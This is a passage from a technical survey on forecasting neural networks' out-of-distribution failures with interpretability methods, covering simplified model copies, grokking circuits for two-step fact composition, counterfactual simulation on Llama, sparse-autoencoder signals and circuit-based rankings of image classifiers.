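The effects of ablation in distribution also poorly predicted its effects out of distribution. Spreading the attention evenly reduced in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average but had large effects out of distribution, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A researcher who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would conclude that the attention patterns hardly matter. Li and colleagues suspect that other parts of the network compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. In the question models, ablating the heads that predicted the rule changed out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point,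 so those heads neither supported nor suppressed the rule.

### Simplified copies that stop matching the original

Interpretability researchers often discard most of the detail in a network's activations and describe a clear pattern in what is left. In effect, they are describing a simplified copy of the network. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) built such copies and checked whether they still behaved like the originals under distribution shift.

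They simplified individual attention heads. A head compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each earlier position and attends most where the two match. Friedman and colleagues used three methods:

- **Singular value decomposition** finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most over 1,000 training strings. The copy keeps only the first few directions.
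- **Clustering** sorts the keys and queries from those strings into groups. The copy replaces each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
- **One-hot attention** gives all of a head's attention to the highest-scoring position. It requires no data.

The main test used two-layer transformers that predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks appeared to follow an algorithm people had already written for this task, in which the first layer computes the nesting depth and the second finds the most recent unmatched opening bracket. On bracket arrangements from the training data, a copy that kept four of the 32 dimensions gave almost the same answers as the original. On new arrangements, the original remained nearly perfect but the copy often disagreed with it, so someone relying on the copy would have predicted errors that the original did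 not make.

The copy with one-hot attention made the opposite mistake. It matched the original model on new arrangements, but on strings nested more than ten deep it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. A forecast based on the copy would therefore have overestimated the original's accuracy on those strings.

Friedman and colleagues partly explained why the low-dimensional copies failed. These copies preserve whether a bracket's depth is odd or even but blur finer differences, so they confuse depths two levels apart. At shallow depths, which were in distribution, a copy with eight dimensions made much the same mistakes as the original network. At depths 11 and 12, which were out of distribution, it failed in cases that the original handled correctly.

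The gap also appeared in four-layer models trained to predict Java code one character at a time, whose simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gap came from simplifying a single head that seemed to belong to an induction circuit. When the models had to complete a word that had appeared before, this left 75% of the predictions unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in an unseen language. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, or on a task of translating commands into actions when the test combined a familiar verb with other words in new ways. A simplified model's faithfulness under one shift is therefore weak evidence that it will be faithful under another.

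A simplified copy of a network makes a definite prediction for every new input, so there is no room to reinterpret the prediction afterwards. Friedman and colleagues' own understanding of the network was less precise. They acknowledge that they could not say in advance where it would represent the deeper nesting levels, and that they would have had to reverse-engineer the lower layers to do so.

### A circuit that explains a failure

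The bracket studies tested which rule a network follows, while Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, looked for the cause of a known failure to combine facts. A model given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in". Wang and colleagues built an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts about them. They trained an eight-layer transformer on every fact individually, but used only 95% of the facts in two-step training questions. The out-of-distribution questions combined facts from the remaining 5%.

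The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it could answer at most 9.2% of new questions about the facts used in training questions. With roughly 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them. This late change from memorising to generalising is called *grokking*. On questions about the reserved facts, which the training questions had not used, accuracy was still zero after two million steps. On a second task, comparing an attribute such as age between two entities, the same kind of transformer also succeeded with reserved facts.

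To find out why, Wang and colleagues translated activations into the words they most resembled and swapped activations between inputs. In the composition task, the layers up to the fifth look up the first fact and produce the linking entity, Michelle. The later layers look up the second fact, her year of birth. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so the later layers need their own copy of the second fact. Training stores a fact there only if it has served as the second step of a question, and the reserved facts never have. In the comparison task, the lower layers look up both ages in parallel and the upper layers only compare them, so one copy of each fact is enough.

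This explanation came after the results. Wang and colleagues had already seen composition fail and comparison succeed when they went looking for the circuits. But the explanation has consequences that people could test later, and some of them hold:

- *Sharing weights should help.* If the early and late layers use the same weights, one copy of a fact can serve both steps. Wang and colleagues retrained the model with its first four and last four layers sharing weights, and it began to answer questions about reserved facts, though it learned this much more slowly than the familiar questions. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, later found the same with four layers applied repeatedly. Two passes were enough for some success, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer stayed at zero.
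- *A reserved fact should work as the first step and fail as the second.* Wang and colleagues had used reserved facts for both steps. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, mixed them with familiar facts and found this pattern, although they presented it as a new observation and not as a test of the circuit.

Other results show that missing copies are only part of the problem. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, in which the reserved facts concerned 500 entities that had never appeared in any two-step question. A transformer that passed its input through the same layers twice answered only 8.3% of these questions, but 71.1% of new questions about familiar facts. After the first pass, its activations identified the linking entity almost perfectly, and the model could recall every individual fact in a single pass. It failed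 because the activation vector for "Michelle" after the first pass pointed in a very different direction from the vector the network receives when "Michelle" is an input word. When Fu and colleagues replaced about half of the first vector with the second, accuracy rose to nearly 100% without any retraining. Wang and colleagues' explanation correctly implied that sharing weights would help, but it gave no reason to expect that the model would still fail most of the questions.

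In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to networks that already had the two-step circuit. The networks could use a new fact in the first step but not in the second, even when they had correctly found the linking entity, so having the circuit doesn't guarantee success on new facts. Storage therefore isn't the only obstacle, because if it were, a network with shared weights should have been able to use a new fact in either step. They also produced a network that answered questions about reserved facts accurately without finding the linking entity in its middle layers, which means that accurate answers don't show that a network has the circuit.

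Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, got standard transformers to combine separately learned facts without sharing any weights. They added trivial training examples that map each linking entity to itself, such as "Michelle" to "Michelle". The networks then learned to associate the first entity directly with the final answer, skipping the second lookup. This worked almost perfectly when each entity had one first-step relation, but accuracy fell steadily as that number rose to nine. The result is compatible with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in their own networks, but it means that a small change in the training data can produce a network without that circuit. A forecast based on the circuit therefore applies only to networks that have learned it.

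### A third rule that nobody planned

Li and colleagues designed their parenthesis task around two rules, but 18 of the 270 models followed neither out of distribution. Those 18 labeled a string True if it began with an opening parenthesis and False otherwise. This rule would correctly label only 75% of in-distribution strings, but the 18 models scored at least 99% on them, so they must have used a more accurate method in distribution and relied on the first symbol alone only out of distribution.

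All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. Saved copies from earlier in training show that many one-layer models judge unfamiliar strings this way for a time, and that those trained with weight decay later stop doing so. Li and colleagues think the heuristic survives in a leftover circuit that the network has learned to suppress on familiar inputs, but they have not located that circuit. If they are right, the circuit would be as easy to miss in distribution as the silent unit in the two-input network. The researchers learned of the third rule by running the out-of-distribution test.

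Nobody has a list of the rules a large language model might follow, so leftover rules of this kind would be harder to notice. There is also usually one finished model instead of hundreds, and Li and colleagues needed a population of models with known out-of-distribution behaviour to establish that hierarchical heads are associated with nesting. They also expect individual heads to matter less as models grow. The 100 BERTs would be a natural intermediate case, since a forecaster could try to rank their out-of-distribution performance from their attention on ordinary MNLI pairs.

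## Predicting which answers a language model will get wrong

In their paper on internal causal mechanisms, Huang and colleagues tested whether a mechanistic explanation of a large language model helps users know which of its answers to trust. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, and five tasks for which earlier research had worked out at least part of the mechanism. They altered the prompts in ways that caused more mistakes and tried to predict which answers were wrong.

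### Transplanting a price check

Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, tests whether the model still uses the mechanism that gave right answers on familiar prompts. On the task of deciding whether an item's price lies between two amounts, it has four steps:

1. Propose an algorithm, in this case to answer yes if the price passes both a lower-bound check and an upper-bound check.
2. Locate each check in the network. Distributed alignment search, trained on 10,000 pairs of familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, finds the directions in activation space that encode it. In Llama, both checks sit at the whole-number part of the item's price, the lower-bound check around layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check around layers 11 and 12.
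3. Transplant a value. Suppose a prompt full of typos asks whether an item costing 12 lies between 5 and 10. Run the model on it and copy the activations for "below the upper bound" into a run on a familiar prompt, such as one where the item costs 7 and the model correctly answers yes. Since 12 is above 10, the algorithm implies that the answer should change to no.
4. Repeat this with k familiar prompts and count how often the expected answer appears.

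The score for the new prompt is

score = (1/k) · Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = yᵢ*],

where yᵢ is the model's answer after the transplant into the i-th familiar prompt, yᵢ* is the answer the algorithm implies, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If nine of ten transplants produce "no", the score is 0.9 and the model has probably answered the misspelled question correctly. If most of them leave the answer at "yes", the activations don't contain a value that the rest of the network can use, and the original answer is probably wrong.

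The familiar prompts differ in everything except the transplanted check, so averaging over them separates the check's effect from that of its surroundings. Familiar prompts with a price below the lower bound are useless for this, because the answer is no regardless of the upper-bound check's result. Llama even seems to skip the upper-bound check in such cases.

*Value probing* uses the same activations but takes less compute. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value from these activations, for example whether the price is below the upper bound. The score for a new prompt is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely value. A probability of 0.97 suggests that the model has computed the check cleanly, while 0.55 suggests that the activations lie close to the boundary between the two values, or away from those for familiar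 prompts.

Neither method needs examples of wrong answers. Huang and colleagues compared them with two common alternatives. One is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to either the first few words of its output or the words that contain the answer. The other is a correctness probe, which is trained on examples of right and wrong answers to tell them apart by the model's activations.

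### Ten altered prompts

Besides the price task, Huang and colleagues used four others. In the name task, the model reads a sentence about two people and outputs the name that appears only once. In the city task, it names the country a city is in. The MMLU task consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. In the unlearning task, the model is instructed to pretend it doesn't know the Harry Potter books, and a user then asks which book a passage comes from; a correct response doesn't reveal the book.

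Each task had two altered versions. Accuracy fell by as little as one point, from 97% to 96% when the Harry Potter passages were longer, and by as much as 27 points, from 98% to 71% on a rephrased name task. The AUC-ROC scores on seven of the ten shifts, with at least one from each task, were:

| Shift | Best confidence score | Best probe at a non-causal location | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
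| Price: new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese instead of American | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities: prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.939 |
| Cities: all examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: extra option reading "The correct answer is A" | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
| Unlearning: longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Unlearning: rephrased request | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.772 |

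Simulation had the highest score on eight of the ten shifts. With Chinese names, it ranked almost every wrong answer below every right one. Confidence in the answer words scored higher than simulation on the longer Harry Potter passages, at 0.931, but the same measure scored 0.491, no better than guessing, on the rephrased version of that task. The confidence column shows the best of four variants for each shift, and nobody would know in advance which one to use.

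Simulation's score also depends on how researchers identify the model's answer. With the new currency symbol, it scored 0.856 when Huang and colleagues extracted the yes or no from the model's output, but 0.624, no better than confidence, when they used the probabilities of the first words. Extracting the answer requires knowing what form it takes, which is easy for a yes-or-no question and harder for open-ended text. Value probing was less consistent, scoring 0.777 with the new currency symbol but only 0.611 with Chinese names.

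These comparisons change both the method and the location, so they don't show which is responsible. Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of correctness probe at several locations, which helps separate the two. On the six shifts in the price, name and city tasks, a probe at the causal location always beat one at the last word of the prompt, for example by 0.806 to 0.607 with Chinese names. In the other two tasks the causal variable is at the last word, so the two probes were practically the same. A probe on activations with no identified causal role clearly beat one at the causal location only once, by 0.749 to 0.665 on the rephrased name task.

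On familiar price questions, the probe at the last word and the probe at the causal location both scored 0.955, better than simulation's 0.907. With the new currency symbol, the last-word probe fell to 0.627 and the causal-location probe to 0.693. A developer could not have foreseen these drops from the in-distribution results. In the parenthesis models, a good predictor didn't have to be a cause, but in Llama, scores usually fell less under shift at the causal locations.

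Huang and colleagues also varied the strength of one shift in the city task, where they took both of the prompt's worked examples from the same country. With Vietnamese cities, Llama's accuracy was 89%, and the best confidence score and simulation predicted its errors equally well, at 0.933 and 0.932. Such forecasts are most useful when the model is doing badly, and with cities in Suriname its accuracy fell to 72%. The confidence score's predictive performance dropped to 0.739, while simulation's stayed at 0.931.

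### What simulation has to be given

Anyone who knows the algorithm for the price and name tasks can compute the right answer. A one-line program can compare 12 with 10 and grade the model perfectly. Simulation doesn't strictly need the right answer, since it can infer the variable's value from the model's output, but there is little reason to predict errors that a program can find. The city task is more persuasive evidence, because a researcher can know that the model retrieves the country and then outputs it without knowing which country a city is in. Simulation beat every confidence score on both city shifts, though by only 0.03 on one of them.

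Simulation's advantage shrinks where less of the mechanism is known. For MMLU, researchers have identified how a model selects the position of an option, but not how it works out the law or algebra behind the answer. On ordinary MMLU prompts, confidence scored 0.810 and simulation 0.785. Simulation led by 0.04 when there was a distracting fifth option. On the rephrased unlearning task, it led by about 0.03, less than the 0.056 standard deviation of its score.

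The choice of shifts also favours the method. Huang and colleagues selected changes that clearly reduced accuracy but left the correct way to solve the task intact, so a model that abandoned the old algorithm was likely to be wrong. If a prompt instead gave the bounds in dollars and the price in yen, a model that compared the bare numbers would be following the old algorithm and giving wrong answers, but simulation would still rate those answers highly. The shifts are also unfamiliar only relative to the prompts used to find the mechanism. Llama's training data are not public and may have contained similar text.

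Half of the answers in each test set were wrong. This proportion doesn't affect the AUC-ROC, but it does affect the share of flags that are false alarms, so a balanced test doesn't show how many a user would see. If a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 20% of right ones, four out of five of its flags are correct on a balanced test. When the model is wrong only 4% of the time, as on the longer Harry Potter passages, only about one flag in seven is correct.

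Simulation also requires k times as many model runs as a confidence score. With about the same compute, one could ask the model the question k times and measure how often it gives the same answer. Huang and colleagues did not include that baseline.

Better explanations of the mechanism usually gave better forecasts. AUC-ROC rose with interchange intervention accuracy until that accuracy approached 100%. Some early-layer locations were exceptions, with strong effects on the answer but poor predictions of errors. The model probably computes the values there correctly even when it later makes a mistake, and a forecast has to use a variable that the model sometimes gets wrong.

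### Signals that need no algorithm

Researchers have published mechanisms for few of the tasks that people actually use language models for. Huang and colleagues suggest relying on structure that many tasks share, such as the multiple-choice format, or having software propose the algorithm. Other researchers have looked for warning signs that can be detected without knowing the algorithm.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) uses a circuit to predict a model's errors without interpreting the circuit. The method repeatedly removes the model's least important connections for a task and trains a small add-on so that the remaining connections, which form the circuit, reproduce the original outputs. The circuit's *margin* is how much higher it scores the right word than a wrong one, for example "are" over "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". Across 11 combinations of task and model,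 this margin predicted the original model's errors with a median AUC-ROC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for an equally small circuit in the unmodified model.

These numbers measure how well the circuit copies the model more than how well anyone can predict the model's errors. The original model is wrong exactly when its margin is negative, so the model's margin would score 1. Larger circuits from the unmodified model had a median of 0.981, and in four of the 11 combinations the "circuit" was the entire network. Computing a margin also requires knowing the correct word. All the test examples were of the same kind as those used to find the circuits, so the experiment doesn't cover distribution shift.

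Sparse autoencoders offer a signal that requires no knowledge of the task. Because an autoencoder learns from a model's usual activations, it may use more dictionary features to reconstruct unusual ones, or reconstruct them less accurately. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested this on a small language model trained only on clean children's stories. They added typos, which the model had practically never seen, and counted the distinct features active in each story. The count rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo.

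Suresh and colleagues combine the two signs of unfamiliarity into an "energy score":

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ).

The first term is the squared error of the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ of the activations x, divided by the typical error s on training data. In the second term, zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it is active. A feature active on half the examples adds nothing, while one active on 1% adds about 4.6 per unit of activation. The score is therefore high when the autoencoder reconstructs the activations badly or when rare features are strongly active.

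In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of active features also rose as typos were added, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in a question had typos. Both trends are for groups of questions, so they don't show that the questions with the most extra features were the ones the model got wrong. The score is imprecise even at detecting typos in single inputs. In the small model, the average score rose from 527.9 to 568.7 when half the words had typos, and scores for stories with typos in 20% of their words overlapped heavily with scores for clean stories.

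Robot errors develop over time, so a warning could come early enough to stop the robot. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studies a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In simulation, the model completed 57 of 100 tasks with normal images and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view. Mahato and Ren trained a probe to recognise activations from shortly before a failure. Within failed attempts, the probe distinguished the last 15 steps before failure from other steps with an AUC-ROC of 0.972. A baseline that measures how much the robot's actions vary when the image changes slightly scored 0.496.

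Mahato and Ren call the result retrospective separability, not prediction, because they trained the probe on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the test runs. The probe may have learned to track how far the task had progressed. When they applied it to shaky camera images without retraining, its score fell to 0.689. On normal images, it gave an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt. Some may have been justified, since the robot often fails on normal images too, but an operator would have to deal with several warnings in nearly every attempt. The study does not identify a mechanism behind the failures.

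### Forecasting whether a correct answer is fragile

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a 2026 competition named after the AI Mathematical Olympiad, sets a harder prediction task. Entrants receive an olympiad problem and a language model that solves it, and must predict whether the model will still succeed after the organisers rewrite the problem (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*). Some rewrites rename variables, add typos or insert irrelevant facts. Others make the problem impossible, so the right response is to report that it has no solution. Entries may use the model's weights, activations or output probabilities.

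Before the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on one model. A probe on the model's activations was right 58.4% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The challenge set its entry deadline for 25 October 2026 and its workshop for 11 December.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult this task is. Whenever two of the four small models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed, so fragility seemed to depend more on the problem than on the model. The team trained probes to predict from a model's activations how long a reference model would reason about a problem. They then forecast that answers to problems with short predicted reasoning would survive.

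On the organisers' hidden cases, the probes were right for 10 of 14 in the small-model track and 14 of 21 in the main track. Always giving the same verdict for a given model was right for 9 and 12. Ishraq and colleagues had chosen both the best fixed verdicts and the probes' thresholds by submitting constant answers and seeing how they scored. On 34 public cases the probes did better, getting 28 right, compared with 18 for fixed verdicts and 24 for a rule based on the length of the problem. But the idea that easier problems are safer had also come from those cases. A model that used only the words of the problem ranked the public cases almost as well as the probes did, with an AUC-ROC of 0.871 against 0.883.

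The pattern reversed on MATH, an older collection of competition problems. The AUC-ROC fell to 0.346, so answers to harder problems were more robust. Ishraq and colleagues attribute most of the reversal to how the problems were rewritten. Most failures came from moving a problem into a different setting, and easy problems had been rewritten this way more often.

They list twenty rejected ideas, including a measure of how familiar the problem's text is to the model. The best of twelve versions of this measure had an AUC-ROC of 0.867 on public data but got only 4 of the 14 hidden cases right. They also found that the organisers' 58.4% for the activation probe came from choosing the best layer after seeing the results. The average over layers was 50.1%, and choosing the layer on separate data gave 55.2%.

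In a small sample of olympiad problems, the rewrite that made the problem impossible decided the label most often. Ishraq and colleagues gave similar impossible problems to Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, one of the small models. It pointed out the contradiction in none of 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the original problem's answer. To predict these failures from a mechanism, a researcher would need to know how a model checks whether a problem's premises are consistent, and Ishraq and colleagues designed none of their methods to find that out.

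## Ranking image classifiers by how they will fare under shift

Warnings about single answers help the people who use a model. Before that, developers have to choose which of many trained models to release, often without labeled data from the place where the model will run. A forecast can help them by ranking the candidates by how accurate they will be there.

Researchers test such forecasts on image collections that show the same classes in several domains. PACS, for example, shows seven classes, including dogs and guitars, in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Other collections contain tissue slides from different hospitals or wildlife pictures from different camera locations. Researchers train a model on some domains, called the source, and forecast its accuracy on another, called the target.

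### Predictors based on outputs

The simplest baseline is *source accuracy*, the test score on held-out source images. Models that score higher on these images tend to score higher on shifted ones too, but source accuracy can't separate models with nearly equal scores, such as the 100 BERTs.

*Average confidence* predicts a classifier's accuracy from its confidence on unlabeled target images. If its highest class probability averages 0.7 on those images, the predicted accuracy is 70%. A refinement uses source data to set a confidence threshold. If the model is right on 90% of held-out source images, the developer finds the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed. The predicted accuracy is then the share of target images that exceed this level. Both versions fail when a new style leaves the model confident but wrong.

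*Agreement* is how often two models give the same label to an image. If they label a sketch differently, at least one is wrong. For many shifts, plotting models' target accuracy against their source accuracy gives a nearly straight line, and plotting pairs' agreement on target images against their agreement on source images gives nearly the same line. Developers can therefore fit the line without target labels and use it to predict a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. In its simplest form, this method ranks models exactly as source accuracy does, but it also estimates how far accuracy will fall.

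### Comparing circuits across styles

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, proposed a predictor based on circuits. If a model recognises dogs with much the same circuit in photographs, paintings and cartoons, it will probably use that circuit on sketches as well. Their Circuit Alignment Score measures this similarity as follows:

1. Take a network already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and freeze its weights. Insert small trainable networks called adapters at several points, and train only these and the final classifier on the source domains.
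2. Run the dog pictures from one domain through the model. Set each adapter neuron to zero in turn and record how much the model's score for "dog" changes. Keep the neurons with the largest effects, 30 per layer on PACS. In vision transformers, do the same with attention heads.
3. Ablate each of the remaining neurons again and record the effect on those in the next adapter layer. Connect the pairs with a large enough effect. The resulting graph is the dog circuit for that domain.
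4. Repeat this for every class and source domain. Then rate the similarity of any two graphs from 0 to 1 by counting the small branching patterns they share.

Let c be the number of classes and Sᵢⱼ the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in another. The score for the two domains is

CAS = (1/c) · Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ − (1/(c(c − 1))) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Sᵢⱼ,

or the mean same-class similarity minus the mean cross-class similarity. Suppose the only classes are dogs and guitars. The dog circuits from photographs and cartoons have a similarity of 0.8, and the guitar circuits 0.6. The two cross-class similarities are 0.3 and 0.2. The score is then 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45. If the cross-class values rose to 0.6 and 0.5, it would fall to 0.15, because the model would be using similar circuits for different objects.

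Banerjee and colleagues trained 48 models, combining four architectures, four training methods and three regularisation settings. They averaged each model's score over pairs of source domains and compared the ranking with accuracy on a domain left out of training. The rank correlations on PACS and two larger collections were:

| Predictor | Data it needs | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
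| Source accuracy | Labeled source | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between models | Unlabeled target | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Confidence threshold | Unlabeled target | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Circuit Alignment Score | Labeled source, several domains | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The advantage was largest on sketches, the hardest PACS target, where the correlation was 0.83 for the alignment score and 0.61 for agreement. For choosing a model, the difference can be smaller than the correlations suggest. With cartoons as the target, a shortlist of the top five models by alignment score included the best one, while the shortlist needed seven models by source accuracy and 18 by confidence threshold.

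### What the alignment score depends on

Banerjee and colleagues describe the score as a prediction from weights alone, meaning that it uses no target data. It still requires labeled source images to train the adapters and find the circuits, and these images have to come from several known domains. With only one source domain, there is no pair of domains to compare, so the score measures only how much the classes' circuits differ, and its correlation with accuracy falls to between about 0.39 and 0.52.

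The paper also calls the score "provably consistent", but the proof covers only part of the forecast. It shows that as the number of sampled domains grows, the models' average scores on them will eventually rank the models as averages over all possible domains would. If two models' averages over all possible domains differ by m, and the difference in their scores has variance σ² across domains, the chance of ranking them wrongly from M randomly drawn domains is at most σ²/(Mm²). With m = 0.1, σ = 0.1 and three domains, this bound is one in three. With m = 0.05 it exceeds 1, so it provides no guarantee.

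To link this score to accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a more accurate model always has a higher long-run score. They support the assumption with the correlations in the table and with a proof for models that are perfectly accurate in every domain. That proof requires any two domains to have some possible images in common, but they measured almost no overlap between photographs and sketches. The assumption could also be false. A network might use different neurons to recognise dogs by fur in photographs and by outline in sketches. It could be accurate on both but would have a low score.

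They also chose the circuit size using the results they wanted to predict. For each dataset, they used the number of neurons per layer that gave the highest correlation with target accuracy, which a forecaster would not know. That number was 30 on PACS, 60 on Office-Home and 164 on DomainNet. Keeping 30 throughout would have given a correlation of 0.78 on Office-Home and probably between 0.65 and 0.70 on DomainNet, which is still higher than source accuracy's correlation, but by less.

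The ranking of training methods is harder to accept. Models trained by invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which penalises a network when the best final classifier differs between training domains, had the highest scores and accuracy, and ordinarily trained models had the lowest. This conflicts with the published results of DomainBed, a standard test suite for such methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), which introduced DomainBed, found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any specialised method, and that IRM did worse than ordinary training on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet.

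The frozen networks and adapters might explain the reversal, since DomainBed's main experiments trained whole networks. But Banerjee and colleagues state in a footnote that their true accuracies come from the DomainBed repository, which makes the conflict more puzzling. The conflict matters because IRM trains a network to treat its training domains alike, and the alignment score is higher for networks that do. If IRM produces similar circuits without better accuracy, the score will rank its models too high. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the 0.88.

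A baseline that used only each model's known settings would also help, since settings alone predicted familiar kinds of parenthesis model better than attention did. The alignment score also ranked models trained by the same method, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96, so it does more than identify the training method. But no two of the 48 models share the same combination of settings, so the experiment doesn't include models that differ only in random seed, as the 100 BERTs do. Banerjee and colleagues expect the score to need far more domains to separate two models that differ only in initialisation or regularisation.

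Noise in circuit extraction is a smaller concern. Circuits from separate samples of the same PACS domain differed by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.50 for circuits from different domains. Better extraction might reduce this noise, since *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports more overlap between circuits found on different image collections after removing unstable components.

### Deep connections and changed circuits

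*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces two circuit scores for vision transformers, one for choosing a model before release and one for monitoring it afterwards. Both start by giving every connection in the network a weight, computed without labels, that estimates how much the output would change if the signal through that connection were fixed at its average value.

*Dependency Depth Bias*, the score for choosing a model, is the logarithm of the ratio between the total weight of connections from deep layers and the total from shallow layers. The score is 0 if the totals are equal and about 2.3, in natural logarithms, if the deep total is ten times the shallow one. The idea is that shallow layers detect colours and textures, which change with the style of a picture, while deep layers represent the object, so a higher score should mean better accuracy under shift. The developer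 computes the score on unlabeled target images, so it can work with one source domain but can't forecast performance on a domain with no collected images.

Peng and colleagues report that Dependency Depth Bias outperforms existing predictors by an average of 13.4%. This figure appears to be an absolute difference in the average of three correlation measures. That average, calculated from the individual results in the supplement to *Inside-Out*, is about 0.76 for Dependency Depth Bias and 0.64 for source accuracy.

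The benefit varied with the type of shift. On PACS, where each model was trained on one style and tested on another, the mean rank correlation was 0.90 for Dependency Depth Bias and 0.88 for source accuracy. On wildlife pictures from new camera locations, it was 0.84 for Dependency Depth Bias and 0.71 for source accuracy. For one of two unseen hospitals, a confidence threshold did slightly better than Dependency Depth Bias (0.76 against 0.73).

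The PACS correlations are high partly because the candidates differ so much in quality. The transformers trained from random weights averaged 20% accuracy on unseen styles, while those pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, averaged about 69%. Source accuracy alone is enough to separate these two groups. Most developers choose among candidates of more similar quality, which are harder to rank.

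Peng and colleagues also designed the score after analysing which connections went with good performance on the same tasks, so those tasks are not an independent test. The score's performance also depends on where "shallow" ends and "deep" begins. For one version, the rank correlation was 0.85 at the best boundary and 0.74 one setting higher. Banerjee and colleagues later ran a more independent check, computing Dependency Depth Bias for their own vision transformers. It reached 0.89 on PACS and 0.79 on Office-Home but only 0.63 on DomainNet, compared with 0.74 for the alignment score on vision transformers.

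Other evidence suggests that deep layers are not generally more robust. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that in pretrained vision transformers, probes on the final layers lost accuracy when a new task's images differed greatly from the pretraining images, while probes on intermediate layers held up better. This makes it less clear why the Dependency Depth Bias score works. It doesn't contradict the score's results, though, because probes measure what information a layer contains, while the score measures which layers affect the output.

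The second score, *Circuit Shift Score*, follows one model across many sets of inputs. It measures the distance between the model's connection weights on familiar images and its weights on new ones, for example by checking whether the same connections still rank as the most important. A large distance suggests that accuracy has fallen. Peng and colleagues report an average gain of 34.1% over existing predictors. To use the distance as an alarm, they calibrate it on images artificially altered with effects such as fog, noise and cartoon styling. The PACS test has only three real target domains, each split at random into thirds to make nine.

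This kind of monitoring requires the new images, so it can detect a problem only as it arises. It is also slower than checking confidence, since finding a circuit took about 1.6 seconds per batch of 32 images, while running the model took 0.12 seconds. *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also studies generalisation through changes in a network's decision mechanism between training and test data.

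### Markers in place of mechanisms

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, argue that AI researchers should find measurements that correlate with later failure and work out the causes afterwards. Reverse-engineering circuits, they say, gives detailed insight but struggles to produce signals that warn of failure in real use. Doctors took the same approach with cholesterol, using it to assess the risk of heart disease long before anyone had mapped how the body processes fats.

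Their measurements come from the layer just before the final classification. Each image becomes a point in that layer's activation space, and the images of one class form a cloud. *Effective dimension*, D, measures how many directions the cloud spreads in, giving the most weight to the points that matter for separating it from other clouds. *Utility*, Ψ, runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 0 when training has shrunk each cloud almost to a point.

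The two measures come from a theory of how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds. If R is the effective radius of the clouds and P is their number, then

N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)),

where N is the number of randomly chosen dimensions needed to keep the clouds separable at least half the time. Two clouds with D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9 need about 11 dimensions. Halving D halves that number, so a low effective dimension makes the familiar classes easier to tell apart.

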